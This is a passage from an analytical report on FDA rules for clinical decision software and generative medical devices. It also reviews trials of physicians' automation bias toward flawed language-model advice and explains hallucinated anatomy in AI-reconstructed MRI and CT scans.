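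The second change is to the reason software for urgent decisions still counts as a device. FDA used to consider time pressure under the third criterion and now considers it under the fourth, because a professional in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. A program that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk can therefore benefit from enforcement discretion, but one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours cannot. Sepsis alarms also remain devices.

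The attention to time pressure is one of the more realistic parts of the guidance, but FDA considers only whether the patient's condition makes the decision urgent. A doctor with forty routine results to review before lunch may have no more time per recommendation than a doctor in an emergency department. In its examples of exempt software, FDA writes that the professional "is expected to have sufficient time and training", but a manufacturer cannot know how a clinic will schedule its staff.

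FDA has also moved automation bias to the fourth criterion. It says the bias increases in urgent situations, when users cannot adequately consider other information. It therefore considers the level of automation and the urgency of the decision when judging whether independent review is possible. It does not address the habit of relying on a system that is nearly always right, which can affect a doctor with plenty of time. Trials in which physicians received wrong advice from a language model test how strong the bias is outside emergencies.

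Finally, FDA recommends four kinds of information for meeting the fourth criterion. The software or its labelling should:

- state its purpose, intended users and intended patients
- identify the medical information it needs as input, and the quality that information should have
- describe in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm, including the data and the results of clinical studies

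The output should show the relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected input data. The FDA warns against information overload and asks developers to put the information most relevant to the decision first.

These recommendations would help with some faults that a clinician cannot see at the bedside. Validation results in the labelling might have shown that the sepsis model Sánchez describes was weak, if its developer had tested it on patients like the hospital's. But this information helps a hospital decide whether to buy a program more than it helps a doctor decide whether a particular recommendation is wrong.

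### Whether a language model can show its basis

The "basis" for a recommendation can mean the evidence that justifies it, such as a guideline and the patient's test results, or whatever led the software to produce it. In a program that applies a guideline's rules, these are the same. The program lists a drug because the patient meets the guideline's conditions for it, so a doctor who checks the conditions has also checked the program's reasoning.

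A language model's explanation for a recommendation may not describe what led the model to produce it. The model generates both the recommendation and the explanation by repeatedly predicting what text is likely to come next, so the explanation is not a record of the computation behind the recommendation. Even if the explanation is a sound argument, a doctor cannot tell by reading it whether it describes what influenced the model.

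FDA's recommendations cover both meanings. One example is a program, trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The use is not urgent, and the professional has the time and training to assess the studies. FDA still considers the program a device, partly because the professional has no information about the key variables that influenced the recommendation. The developer of a language model would struggle to supply that information reliably, and asking the model to list its key variables would only produce more generated text.

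Citations are more useful because they lead to something outside the model. A doctor can check that the cited source exists, supports the claim and applies to the patient. This gives the doctor independent evidence, but only about what the model cited. Suppose a model recommends amoxicillin for a patient with pneumonia and correctly cites a guideline, but misses a penicillin allergy recorded in an old letter. Checking the guideline would confirm the citation but would not reveal the allergy, which appears only in the patient's record.

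A developer can narrow this gap with ordinary software around the model. The product could display the documents and passages it supplied to the model and flag any part of the record it failed to load. In the amoxicillin case, a notice that the old letter was unreadable would tell the doctor where to look. The display would show what information the model received, but not how much each part affected the output. If the letter had loaded but had no effect on the output, the display would still look reassuring.

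A defender of language models could reply that people have the same limitation. When a colleague recommends a drug, a doctor can't inspect the colleague's brain and doesn't need to. The doctor weighs the stated reasons against the patient's condition and the literature. On this view, a clinician can independently review a model's recommendation if the evidence for it is available.

This reply works for recommendations that rest on a few facts the doctor can look up, such as a dose adjustment based on kidney function and body weight. It works less well when the model condenses a 300-page record into one suggestion, because checking for omissions would mean reading the record. The doctor then has to rely on the model for at least part of the judgement, which the fourth criterion is meant to exclude. A language model could plausibly meet the criterion for some tasks and fail it for others, even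 within a single product, so a product that answers any question a doctor types is hard to classify in advance.

### The discussion paper on generative devices

FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, published on 18 August 2026, is a discussion paper, not guidance or draft guidance. It changes no policy and leaves open whether FDA has the legal authority to do what it discusses. It applies only to functions that are devices, so it does not affect software already excluded from device regulation under the four criteria.

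FDA suggests judging the risk of a generative function on two axes. The first is how independently the function acts. As the law firm behind Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes it, this axis has four positions:

- information that does not direct an action, such as a score for future cardiovascular risk
- information that directs an action, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care
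- action under a health professional's supervision
- fully autonomous action

The second axis is how severe the consequences of relying on a wrong output would be. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, reports some of the agency's examples. Advice to use hydrocortisone on poison ivy is low on this axis. Advice on whether chest pain warrants an emergency department visit is high, even though the device only provides information. A device that autonomously prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than one that autonomously starts orders for clot-dissolving drugs in a stroke.

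FDA treats informing and directing as two ends of a continuum. According to the law firm Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), an output can become more directive as it grows more specific and personal, even if it avoids the word "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. A chatbot can also start with general information and gradually move towards giving instructions, so FDA is considering how to assess whole conversations.

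The first axis depends on supervision making a difference. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the two axes to the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks. As a function becomes more autonomous, oversight decreases and a wrong output becomes more likely to cause harm. How much more likely depends on how good the oversight was. If the supervising clinician catches only 3 of 50 faulty prescriptions, supervision is barely safer than autonomy. Placing a supervised function lower on the axis would be justified only if somebody had measured the supervisor's detection rate.

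### Users who cannot recognise an error

FDA considers whether users can recognise errors. It asks whether functions for patients carry more risk because patients may be less able to judge an output's reliability, and it asks a similar question about generalists using tools in a specialist's field. Crowell & Moring also note that FDA is concerned about functions for laboratory diagnostics, measurement and signal processing. A clinician often cannot verify a calculated value without repeating the measurement, so FDA is considering a higher risk rating for these functions even though they only provide information.

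The law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that FDA itself relates the question of whether a user can evaluate an output to the statute's independent-review criterion. Under the statute, a professional's ability to review the advice helps determine whether the product is a device. In FDA's discussion paper, the product is already a device, and a user's inability to evaluate its output raises its risk and therefore the amount of evidence FDA might expect. The discussion paper's approach is safer because some evidence requirements would remain even if an assumption about the user were wrong.

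However, FDA would oddly account for the user's ability on the axis for consequences. An insulin dose ten times too high does the same damage whether a patient or an endocrinologist reads it first, though the endocrinologist is more likely to stop it. A separate rating for how easily the intended user can detect an error would make the assumption about the user's ability explicit, and a manufacturer could then test it.

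### Testing the device like a doctor

FDA is considering an assessment, modelled on how medicine trains and licenses clinicians, to decide whether a device is good enough for the market. A generative device can receive endless inputs, so nobody can test them all, just as an examiner cannot test a doctor on every possible patient. The manufacturer would first run benchmarks on the finished product, not just the underlying language model, and then confirm the results under more realistic clinical conditions.

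Innolitics lists ten elements that the benchmarks could cover, several of which indirectly concern the human user. A device that expresses false confidence about contested or outdated information would fail on safety. Communication tests would cover health literacy, coercive language and automation bias. For agentic systems, which plan and carry out several steps by themselves, the benchmarks would test whether the system stops for a human check before taking an irreversible action. FDA separately asks whether such systems need more evaluation because they leave fewer opportunities for human review.

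FDA describes five methods for clinical confirmation, which differ in what they could show about oversight. In a retrospective evaluation, the manufacturer runs the device on past patients' data. In shadow deployment, the device runs alongside real care, but nobody treating the patient sees its outputs. Both can show how often the device is wrong, but neither includes a user who might catch the error. Standardised patient interactions use trained actors, who already know what is supposed to be wrong with them. In clinician adjudication, qualified experts judge how the device handled real cases, and they will presumably find more errors than a busy doctor would because finding errors is their task.

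The fifth method, a prospective study, can follow ordinary users of the device and could measure how many faulty outputs they stop. FDA says it might not require such a study in every case. That is reasonable for low-risk functions, but a device whose safety case depends on a supervising clinician could then reach the market without anyone having tested the supervision. A simulation with planted errors would be cheaper than a full clinical trial and would provide much of the missing evidence.

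The competency approach nevertheless has an advantage over the fourth criterion, because it tests the device's own performance, and a better device leaves the user fewer errors to catch. Lenz questions how new the approach is, arguing that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation, which device makers already carry out. She also objects that FDA does not discuss how developers should define the design requirements that would determine the pass marks.

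FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Independent clinicians might regularly review a sample of real inputs and outputs, and could find faults that the original users missed. Innolitics strongly supports this exchange, partly because it would save manufacturers money before they have any revenue. Patients would bear more of the risk in the meantime, so it matters how quickly a sample of a given size would expose a serious fault. Lenz adds that FDA has suggested similar exchanges before but has been reluctant to make them.

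### The comments and what may follow

FDA accepted comments until 19 October 2026. The Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society's *GenAI* reports more than 500, with widely varying advice. One was *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, whose members include device manufacturers and AI developers. The Chamber supports the two axes in principle but wants objective criteria for placing a product on them. It also wants FDA to decide whether a function is a device before assessing its risk, and to test specific clinical tasks instead of general "competency".

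The Chamber opposes treating tools as riskier just because patients use them. It argues that FDA should consider every step from output to clinical action, including the "presence and qualifications of any human reviewer". A tool that prepares a patient for a future appointment does differ from one that recommends changing a medication today. But a reviewer's presence and qualifications, though easy to document, are weak evidence of how many errors that person catches. A patient may also act on the tool's output before the appointment.

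FDA may take years to turn any of this into policy. The law firm Covington notes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the agency published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but key guidance came only years later. Covington adds that FDA has not explained which generative functions count as devices, or how positions on the two axes correspond to the three existing device risk classes.

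Congress may redraw the first of those lines. Senator Bill Cassidy, who chairs the Senate's health committee, released a discussion draft of a PATIENT AI Act and invited comments until 1 December. According to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight*, the bill would specify which AI health products fall under FDA and which fall under the federal office for health information technology. The committee says this division would subject higher-risk tools to rigorous scrutiny and widen access to lower-risk ones.

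## Physicians given wrong advice by a language model

The AI Act and the American exemption both rely on a clinician to notice when a system's advice is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, reports a trial that tested whether physicians do so. The researchers planted errors in a language model's advice and compared the physicians who received it with others who received the advice unaltered. They ran the trial in Pakistan between 20 June and 15 August 2025.

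All 44 physicians in the trial had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically. Each then had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients described in short written vignettes. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations for each case, and they also had access to conventional reference sources. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to unmodified recommendations and the other 22 to recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

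Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group they came from. *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), the trial's entry in the American Economic Association's register, describes the marking scheme. Participants had to name three possible diagnoses, give findings for and against each, choose a leading diagnosis and propose up to three next steps, so the score reflects their reasoning as well as their final answer.

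Physicians who were offered sound advice scored 84.9% on average, while those offered partly flawed advice scored 73.3%. For the leading diagnosis alone, the averages were 90.5% and 76.1%.

### How large the effect was

Qazi and colleagues report a gap of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7), which is larger than the 11.6-point difference between 84.9 and 73.3 because it is adjusted. The adjustment uses a statistical model to estimate what the gap would have been if the two groups had been alike in certain respects. Random assignment makes groups alike on average, but with only 22 physicians in each, one group can easily get more of the stronger physicians by chance. If the physicians offered flawed advice would have scored 2.4 points higher than the others on identical advice, the unadjusted gap would understate the harm by 2.4 points, and the adjustment would add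 those points back.

For the leading diagnosis, the adjusted gap is also larger than the raw gap, at 18.3 points (interval 10.0 to 26.6) compared with 14.4. The intervals include the raw gaps, so the raw and adjusted figures support the same conclusion.

Both figures probably understate how much a wrong recommendation lowers a physician's score, because they average over six cases and only three contained planted errors. If the second group did as well as the first on the three sound cases, the whole loss came from the flawed ones, and the raw gap of 14.4 points doubles to about 29 on those cases. Physicians would then have scored about 62% for the leading diagnosis on flawed cases, compared with about 90% for physicians offered sound advice.

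About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial for practising doctors. The other 30% did not see its advice, so it could not have misled them. If the whole drop in scores came from those who did consult it, their scores for the leading diagnosis fell by about 41 points on the flawed cases. This is rough arithmetic on published averages, and it assumes that physicians who consulted the model did so on every case.

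The 62% does not measure how often physicians noticed that the advice was wrong. A physician could reach the right diagnosis without opening the advice, and another could notice the error but fail to work out what the patient had.

The trial also does not show how the physicians would have done with no advice. The comparison group received sound recommendations, which may have raised its scores, so part of the gap could reflect the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice. A third group working without the model would have shown how far the errors lowered physicians' scores below their unaided level.

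Other experiments include such a baseline, and they suggest that bad advice makes clinicians less accurate. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports an earlier trial by Jabbour's team, in which predictions from a systematically biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy from its baseline to 61.7%. Adding explanations raised it to 63.9%, which was not a statistically significant improvement. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it compared each reader's performance with and without the AI.

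The trial also did not compare trained physicians with untrained ones. As Sánchez points out, it shows that 20 hours of training did not prevent the effect in this group, but not that the training was useless. Untrained physicians might have done worse. The result suggests that a hospital that has to assign competent overseers under Article 26 cannot treat a course certificate as proof that someone will catch errors.

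### Whether the bias is about machines

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that wrong information from any source harms reasoning, so the result need not show a bias specific to machines. A colleague or a textbook might have misled the physicians just as badly. The trial could not rule this out because it had no group that received the same wrong advice from a person.

To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give physicians the same advice, some of it wrong, and tell half that it came from an AI and half that it came from a human expert. Wrong advice should cause more errors under the AI label if the bias is specific to machines, and about as many under either label if Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are right.

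Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, had already run this comparison with chest X-rays. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine. Each reviewed eight cases, six with accurate advice and two with inaccurate advice. Human experts wrote all the advice, but half the participants believed it came from an AI system.

Radiologists performed about 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians about 38% better. The label did not significantly affect accuracy in either group, and wrong advice was not significantly more harmful under one label than the other. These results support Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, but they do not prove that the label has no effect. Among the non-radiologists, the difference between labels had a p-value of 0.08, so a modest effect is possible.

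Physicians' opinions of the advice poorly predicted how they used it. The radiologists rated advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but their diagnoses depended on it no less. In a later experiment with correct advice, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians rated the AI's advice higher than the human's. Hospital staff who say in a survey that they are sceptical of AI may therefore still follow its wrong recommendations.

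The X-ray experiment does not fully settle the matter for language models. It had to hold the wording constant, so it could not test whether a model's usual style makes its errors more convincing. A language model can write several confident paragraphs for every patient, while a tired colleague might just say "could be a pneumothorax, have another look". To test this, researchers would have to vary the wording as well as the label. Physicians may also expect more of AI now than they did in 2021.

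Gaube and colleagues note that physicians typically ask a colleague for advice after reviewing the case themselves, whereas an automated system may show its answer first. Even if physicians weigh the two kinds of advice in the same way, they may see the system's advice before they have formed an opinion to compare it with.

The dispute matters for the choice of remedy, though an error that the physician accepts reaches the patient whatever the cause. Article 14 calls for overseers to remain aware of automation bias, which makes sense if they trust machines in particular too much. If they are too ready to accept any plausible answer, reminding them that it came from a machine may do little. Giving them time to examine the patient's record before they read any advice seems more promising.

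### Experience and individual differences

The best-known experiment on the effect of experience comes from radiology and predates the trials with language models. Sánchez reports that Dratsch and co-authors asked 27 radiologists to assign each of 50 mammograms a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting the categories, but the researchers had made the suggestions up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the system some credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

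| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. With correct suggestions, the groups differed by less than three points, so a hospital that audited only those cases would have missed the benefit of experience.

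Later evidence on the effect of experience is mixed. A scoping review, *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, found 11 studies of how expertise affects clinicians' use of AI advice. In four, experts followed AI advice less often than novices did, and the other seven showed no clear relationship. A later version of the review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found that wrong advice often lowered performance, but that participants agreed with wrong recommendations less often than with correct ones.

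Individuals vary widely within each level of training. In the X-ray experiment, 28% of the radiologists rejected all the wrong advice they received, while another 28% gave the wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong. Among the other physicians, the figures were 17% and 42%. Each person received only two wrong recommendations, so some of this variation must be luck. Even so, Gaube and colleagues found that many of the physicians who were always misled had fairly high accuracy overall, and that no personal characteristic they measured predicted who would be misled. Choosing overseers by seniority or general competence may therefore work less well than a hospital would hope.

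The gap between right and wrong advice was especially large for two X-rays with abnormalities in places that readers often overlook, behind the heart and at the top of the lungs. In both cases, the evidence needed to check the advice was on the screen, but a physician had to know where to look for it, and the advice drew attention elsewhere.

Physicians who followed wrong advice tended to feel less confident in their diagnosis. In terms of signal detection theory, some of them may have sensed that something was wrong, but not strongly enough to act on it. A prompt to look again might help these physicians, but it would help those who were confident in a wrong diagnosis less.

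### Correct advice that doctors reject

An overseer can also fail by rejecting correct advice. A trial that plants errors in the advice and reports one average score can miss this, because a physician who distrusts all the advice will do well on the cases where it is wrong.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), provides indirect evidence of the problem. Fifty American physicians, half of them with access to GPT-4, worked through complex vignettes. Sánchez reports that the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggested that some physicians had dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but they did not test this. Poor prompts could also explain the result, since a vague question may not produce the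 correct suggestion.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, directly measured acceptance and rejection of GPT-4's advice. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked unaided, and the other three received the advice in different formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's own mistakes in the advice and added none.

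| Format of the advice | Cases GPT-4 got right | Wrong diagnosis followed | Correct diagnosis not followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 15 of 20 | 25–31% | 10–19% |
| Ranked list (first entry) | 13 of 20 | 63–80% | 12–25% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 16 of 20 | 30% | 6–9% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation given with the diagnosis was correct. With the single diagnosis, radiologists did not follow between one in ten and one in five correct answers. Because the model was right far more often than wrong, even a low rate of rejection affected many cases.

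The ranked list did worst on both measures. When its explanations were wrong, radiologists followed 80% of the wrong first entries and 75% of the correct ones, so they were no more likely to follow the model when it was right. In three of the seven cases where the first entry was wrong, the right diagnosis was further down the list. These results count against the view that a list of options protects a doctor's judgement better than a single answer. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages physicians from considering other diagnoses.

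The researchers conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify the model's errors, but their data support a narrower claim. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed 30% of the wrong diagnoses, about the same as those who saw a bare diagnosis. That comparison rests on four wrong cases in one format and five in another, not necessarily the same cases. Radiologists who saw the reasoning did accept correct advice more often, and the model was also right slightly more often when asked to reason in steps. A regression that controlled for the model's correctness still favoured the reasoning format. But when the researchers kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, they found no significant advantage.

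Even so, the group given step-by-step reasoning was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the unaided group. Neither of the other formats produced a significant gain. Advice can improve overall diagnostic accuracy even when physicians accept some wrong advice.

The model alone outperformed every group of radiologists, including those who had its advice. Radiologists given step-by-step reasoning overrode about 70% of its wrong diagnoses, or roughly 14% of all cases, but they also rejected some correct ones. Their overall accuracy was below the model's 80%, so at most about half of their overrides of wrong diagnoses can have led to the right one. In the rest, they rejected the model's error but did not find the correct diagnosis.

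A physician who follows the advice to form an opinion before reading the output has something to check the model against, but may also dismiss a correct suggestion because it conflicts with that first impression. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on older diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy when physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis, but helped very little afterwards. Which order is better for patients depends on how often the system is right and how much harm its errors do.

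### Adding a warning signal

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues), a preprint posted in June 2026, reports a second trial by the team that ran the Pakistani one. This time every physician was exposed to flawed advice, and the trial tested whether a warning signal would help. The 72 participants, again trained in AI, evaluated six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

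Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. The second was an accuracy rating for each case, shown with a traffic-light colour. The researchers calculated this rating by averaging the ratings of three language models from different families.

Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be substantial or barely noticeable. The two trials used different models and compared different things, so this result does not show that the cues would recover half of the 14-point loss in the first trial.

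The reported score averages the flawed and accurate cases, so it doesn't measure whether physicians also rejected more correct advice. The trial's registered secondary outcome, as reproduced by Syfrah, is the accuracy of the leading diagnosis, which doesn't count rejections of correct advice either. A gain of 7.6 points could mean that physicians improved by 15.2 points on the flawed cases and did no better or worse on the accurate ones, or that they improved by 20.2 points on the flawed cases and lost 5 points on the accurate ones.

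These two possibilities would have very different consequences in a clinic. If only one recommendation in 20 were wrong, and the effect on each kind of case stayed the same, the cues would raise the average score by about 0.8 points under the first possibility and lower it by about 3.7 points under the second. The score would fall under the second because the small loss on cases with correct advice would apply to 19 cases out of 20. Suspicion therefore helps far more in a trial where half the cases are flawed than it would in ordinary practice.

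The benchmark figure is the same for every case, so it can raise or lower physicians' trust in general but cannot help them tell a good recommendation from a bad one. The traffic light changes from case to case, so it could help them do so. Qazi and colleagues tested the cues only in combination, so the 7.6 points cannot be divided between them.

The planted errors may have made the traffic light look better than it would be in practice. Because the researchers inserted them deliberately, there was no particular reason to expect three other language models to share them. When a model makes a mistake of its own, perhaps because a misleading claim is common in medical texts, models trained on similar texts may well make the same mistake, and the light would turn green. A physician who has learned to rely on the colours would then have less reason to check. The cues would need to be tested on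 errors that models really make, with separate results for correct and incorrect advice.

### What vignettes can show about practice

A vignette experiment can show that wrong advice causes wrong diagnoses, because the researchers know the right answer, randomly assign which physicians see the error, and give every physician the same cases. In a hospital, a doctor who agrees with a wrong recommendation might have reached the same conclusion without it, and nobody may ever discover the mistake.

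These experiments don't show how often physicians miss errors in ordinary work. Some overestimate the rate and others underestimate it. Participants may take less care than they would on a ward, because a fictional patient can't be harmed. They also can't examine the patient, order another test or wait to see whether the treatment works, all of which give a doctor further chances to find a mistake. For these reasons, real oversight could be better than the experiments suggest.

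Other features make the task easier than real work. The physicians had 75 minutes for six cases, more than 12 minutes each, without interruptions. In an editorial on the trial by Jabbour's team, quoted by AuntMinnieEurope, Khera and co-authors expect the time pressure that many clinicians face to compound errors from automation bias. A vignette also puts the relevant facts on one page, whereas in practice an allergy that contradicts a recommendation may be recorded in an eight-year-old letter that nobody has opened.

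The frequency of errors is the hardest feature of the mammography experiment to interpret. Sánchez notes that 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is far more than deployed systems produce, and concludes that the experiment shows radiologists are susceptible but not how large the effect is in routine screening. Frequent errors might make participants unusually alert, in which case the experiment understates the problem. Some of the errors might also be subtler or more persuasive than those a real system would make.

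Finally, the sessions were short. A physician who uses a good system every day for a year will see hundreds of correct recommendations between errors, and Sterz and colleagues would expect attention to slip under those conditions. Seeing ten correct mammogram suggestions at the start of an experiment only weakly approximates them.

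## Radiologists reading images and reports that a model produced

The physicians in those trials could read most of the facts they needed to check the model's advice, but radiologists do not always have the equivalent information. They now work with two kinds of generative system, sometimes for the same patient. An image reconstruction model produces the scan from incomplete or noisy measurements. A reporting model drafts the report while the radiologist still has the scan on the screen.

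### How a model completes a scan

An MRI scanner measures spatial frequencies, which describe how strongly the picture varies at coarse and fine scales, and a computer converts these into an image. A CT scanner works from X-ray projections taken at many angles. Collecting a full set of measurements takes a long time in MRI and exposes the patient to more radiation in CT, so scanners often collect fewer measurements and use software to compensate for the missing ones. Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, reviewed 263 studies and found that learned models can speed up a brain scan fourfold, or up to tenfold in exploratory work.

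The scanner's measurements can be written as *y* = *Ax*, where *x* is the true image as a list of *N* pixel values, *y* is the list of *m* measurements, and *A* describes how the scanner turns the image into measurements. If *m* is smaller than *N*, there are patterns *z* that the scanner cannot register, so that *Az* = 0. These patterns make up the kernel, or null space, of *A*. Adding one to the image doesn't change the measurements, because *A*(*x* + *z*) = *Ax* + *Az* = *Ax*. The measurements therefore fit many different images equally well.

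Suppose an image has two pixels and the scanner measures only the sum of their brightness values, which is 10. The pixels could be 5 and 5, or 9 and 1, and both fit the data equally well. Older software selects one using a fixed rule, such as favouring images with few abrupt changes. A learned model instead uses patterns from its training examples, which pair incomplete measurements with complete images. If neighbouring pixels were nearly always alike in those examples, it returns 5 and 5. That is right for most patients, but it erases a small bright lesion in a patient whose true values are 9 and 1. A model trained on many scans with lesions could make the opposite mistake and add a bright spot to a healthy patient's image.

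More data helps only if it clearly separates the possibilities. Suppose the scanner also measures one hundredth of the difference between the two pixels. This second measurement is 0 for the healthy tissue and 0.08 for the lesion. To reconstruct the lesion, the model has to magnify the measurement a hundredfold, so random noise of 0.08 will make a lesion appear in a healthy patient's image. A model that ignores the weak signal avoids this error but removes real lesions from the image.

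Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020) proved in *The troublesome kernel* that a learned method can outperform older ones but become unstable as a result, so that a tiny change in the input causes a large change in the image. They also proved that harmful changes can arise from ordinary random noise with a probability above zero, though that probability could be very small.

### False anatomy in experiments

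Researchers had demonstrated the instability before they could explain it. *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (2019) tested several reconstruction networks by searching for small changes to the input that would upset them. Barely visible changes produced misleading artefacts, though some networks were more susceptible than others. Gottschling and colleagues showed that a network can also lose real details. They tested a network trained to reconstruct images of ellipses. When the test image also contained a small bird and a logo, the network washed both out and distorted a nearby ellipse.

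More recent networks have the same weakness. In *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026) tested two widely studied designs on brain and knee scans and found that very small, deliberately chosen disturbances could make the networks add a structure that was not there. These were worst cases, so the result does not show how often such errors happen in a hospital. It is also not settled whether older methods are safer, and Buğday and colleagues acknowledge that other studies have reached conflicting conclusions.

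Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration have worked on finding such errors automatically. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (Kc, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which does not represent FDA policy, describes a model that turned one continuous loop of bowel into two when sharpening a low-resolution CT image. In another image, the model changed fat to air. Radiologists look carefully for air in unexpected places because in the abdomen it can mean a perforated bowel.

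The researchers' detector cuts the model's image and a reference image of the same patient into small patches and compares each pair at different levels of detail. It flags a patch if the pair stops matching at a level coarser than a set cut-off. The researchers chose the cut-off using patches that they had marked as false after consulting a medical officer, or that they expected to be false based on imaging theory.

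| Image tested | Patches flagged as containing false structure |
|---|---|
| CT, sharpened by a model, familiar type of image | 3.7% |
| CT, sharpened by the same model, unfamiliar type of image | 6.5% |
| MRI, full measurements, standard conversion | 1.0% |
| MRI, a third of the measurements, standard conversion | 30.6% |
| MRI, a third of the measurements, learned model | 21.9% |
| MRI, a third of the measurements, older rule-based method | 21.4% |

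The learned MRI model made fewer errors than the standard conversion of the same measurements. But the standard conversion also looks worse, which gives the radiologist some warning, while the model's image looked about as good as the true one. A hospital that judged the software by how clean its images looked would see an improvement, even though the detector still flagged something as false in about a fifth of the patches. The rule-based method did about as badly, so the danger comes from filling in missing data in general, not only from learned models.

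These rates come from small tests of research models. The CT figures are from 188 images of one patient, and the team had also used five of those images to set the detector's cut-off. The MRI figures are from four scans of children, using a model trained on adults. Some flagged patches would not matter to a diagnosis, and the detector missed errors in some slices that it caught only in neighbouring ones.

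### Quality scores and small lesions

Developers usually judge reconstruction software with scores that average the error over the whole image. A common one is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, measured in decibels, which rises as the average squared difference from a reference image falls. Mai and colleagues calculated how much this score would change if a model erased a 100-cubic-millimetre lacunar infarct, a small stroke deep in the brain. A stroke of that size occupies less than one ten-thousandth of the brain's volume. Under their assumptions about the other errors in the image, erasing it would change the score by about 0.03 decibels.

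Buğday and colleagues tried to use standard scores to identify reconstructions that contained false structures, but the scores of reconstructions with and without them overlapped almost completely. When Kc and colleagues trained a more advanced CT model, its standard scores improved, but their detector flagged more patches. They caution that some of the extra flags may have been false alarms.

Radiologists could judge the images instead, but researchers seldom compare their judgments with the scores. Only 18 of the 263 studies, or 6.8%, recorded both a quality score and a reader's assessment of the same data. Mai and colleagues linked generative methods to hallucination in 39% of cases, but only 11.3% of the studies of these methods included readers. No named dataset covered acute stroke or haemorrhage, so developers could not have used one to check whether their models preserve them. Mai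 and colleagues took their categories mainly from titles and abstracts and treat every count as a minimum. Their review does not estimate how often software used in hospitals erases a lesion. That rate might be very low, but the usual tests could not confirm this.

### What a radiologist could compare the image with

A radiologist's training is of limited help in spotting a structure that a model has invented. Kc and colleagues note that medical professionals can often recognise older kinds of artefact, such as the streaks around a metal implant, because these do not look like anatomy. The model has learned from real scans what bowel looks like, so a second loop of bowel that it invents looks real.

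The raw measurements would not help radiologists either, because a person cannot interpret a list of spatial frequencies until software has turned it into an image. A computer could catch some faults by checking whether the finished image fits the measurements. It would not catch a false structure that lies in the null space, because by definition the measurements are the same with or without it.

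The FDA team's detector needs a complete reference scan, so it is suitable for testing a product before sale, when the developer can take complete scans and discard part of the data. A hospital using the product has only the patient's incomplete scan, and would not need the model if it had a complete one.

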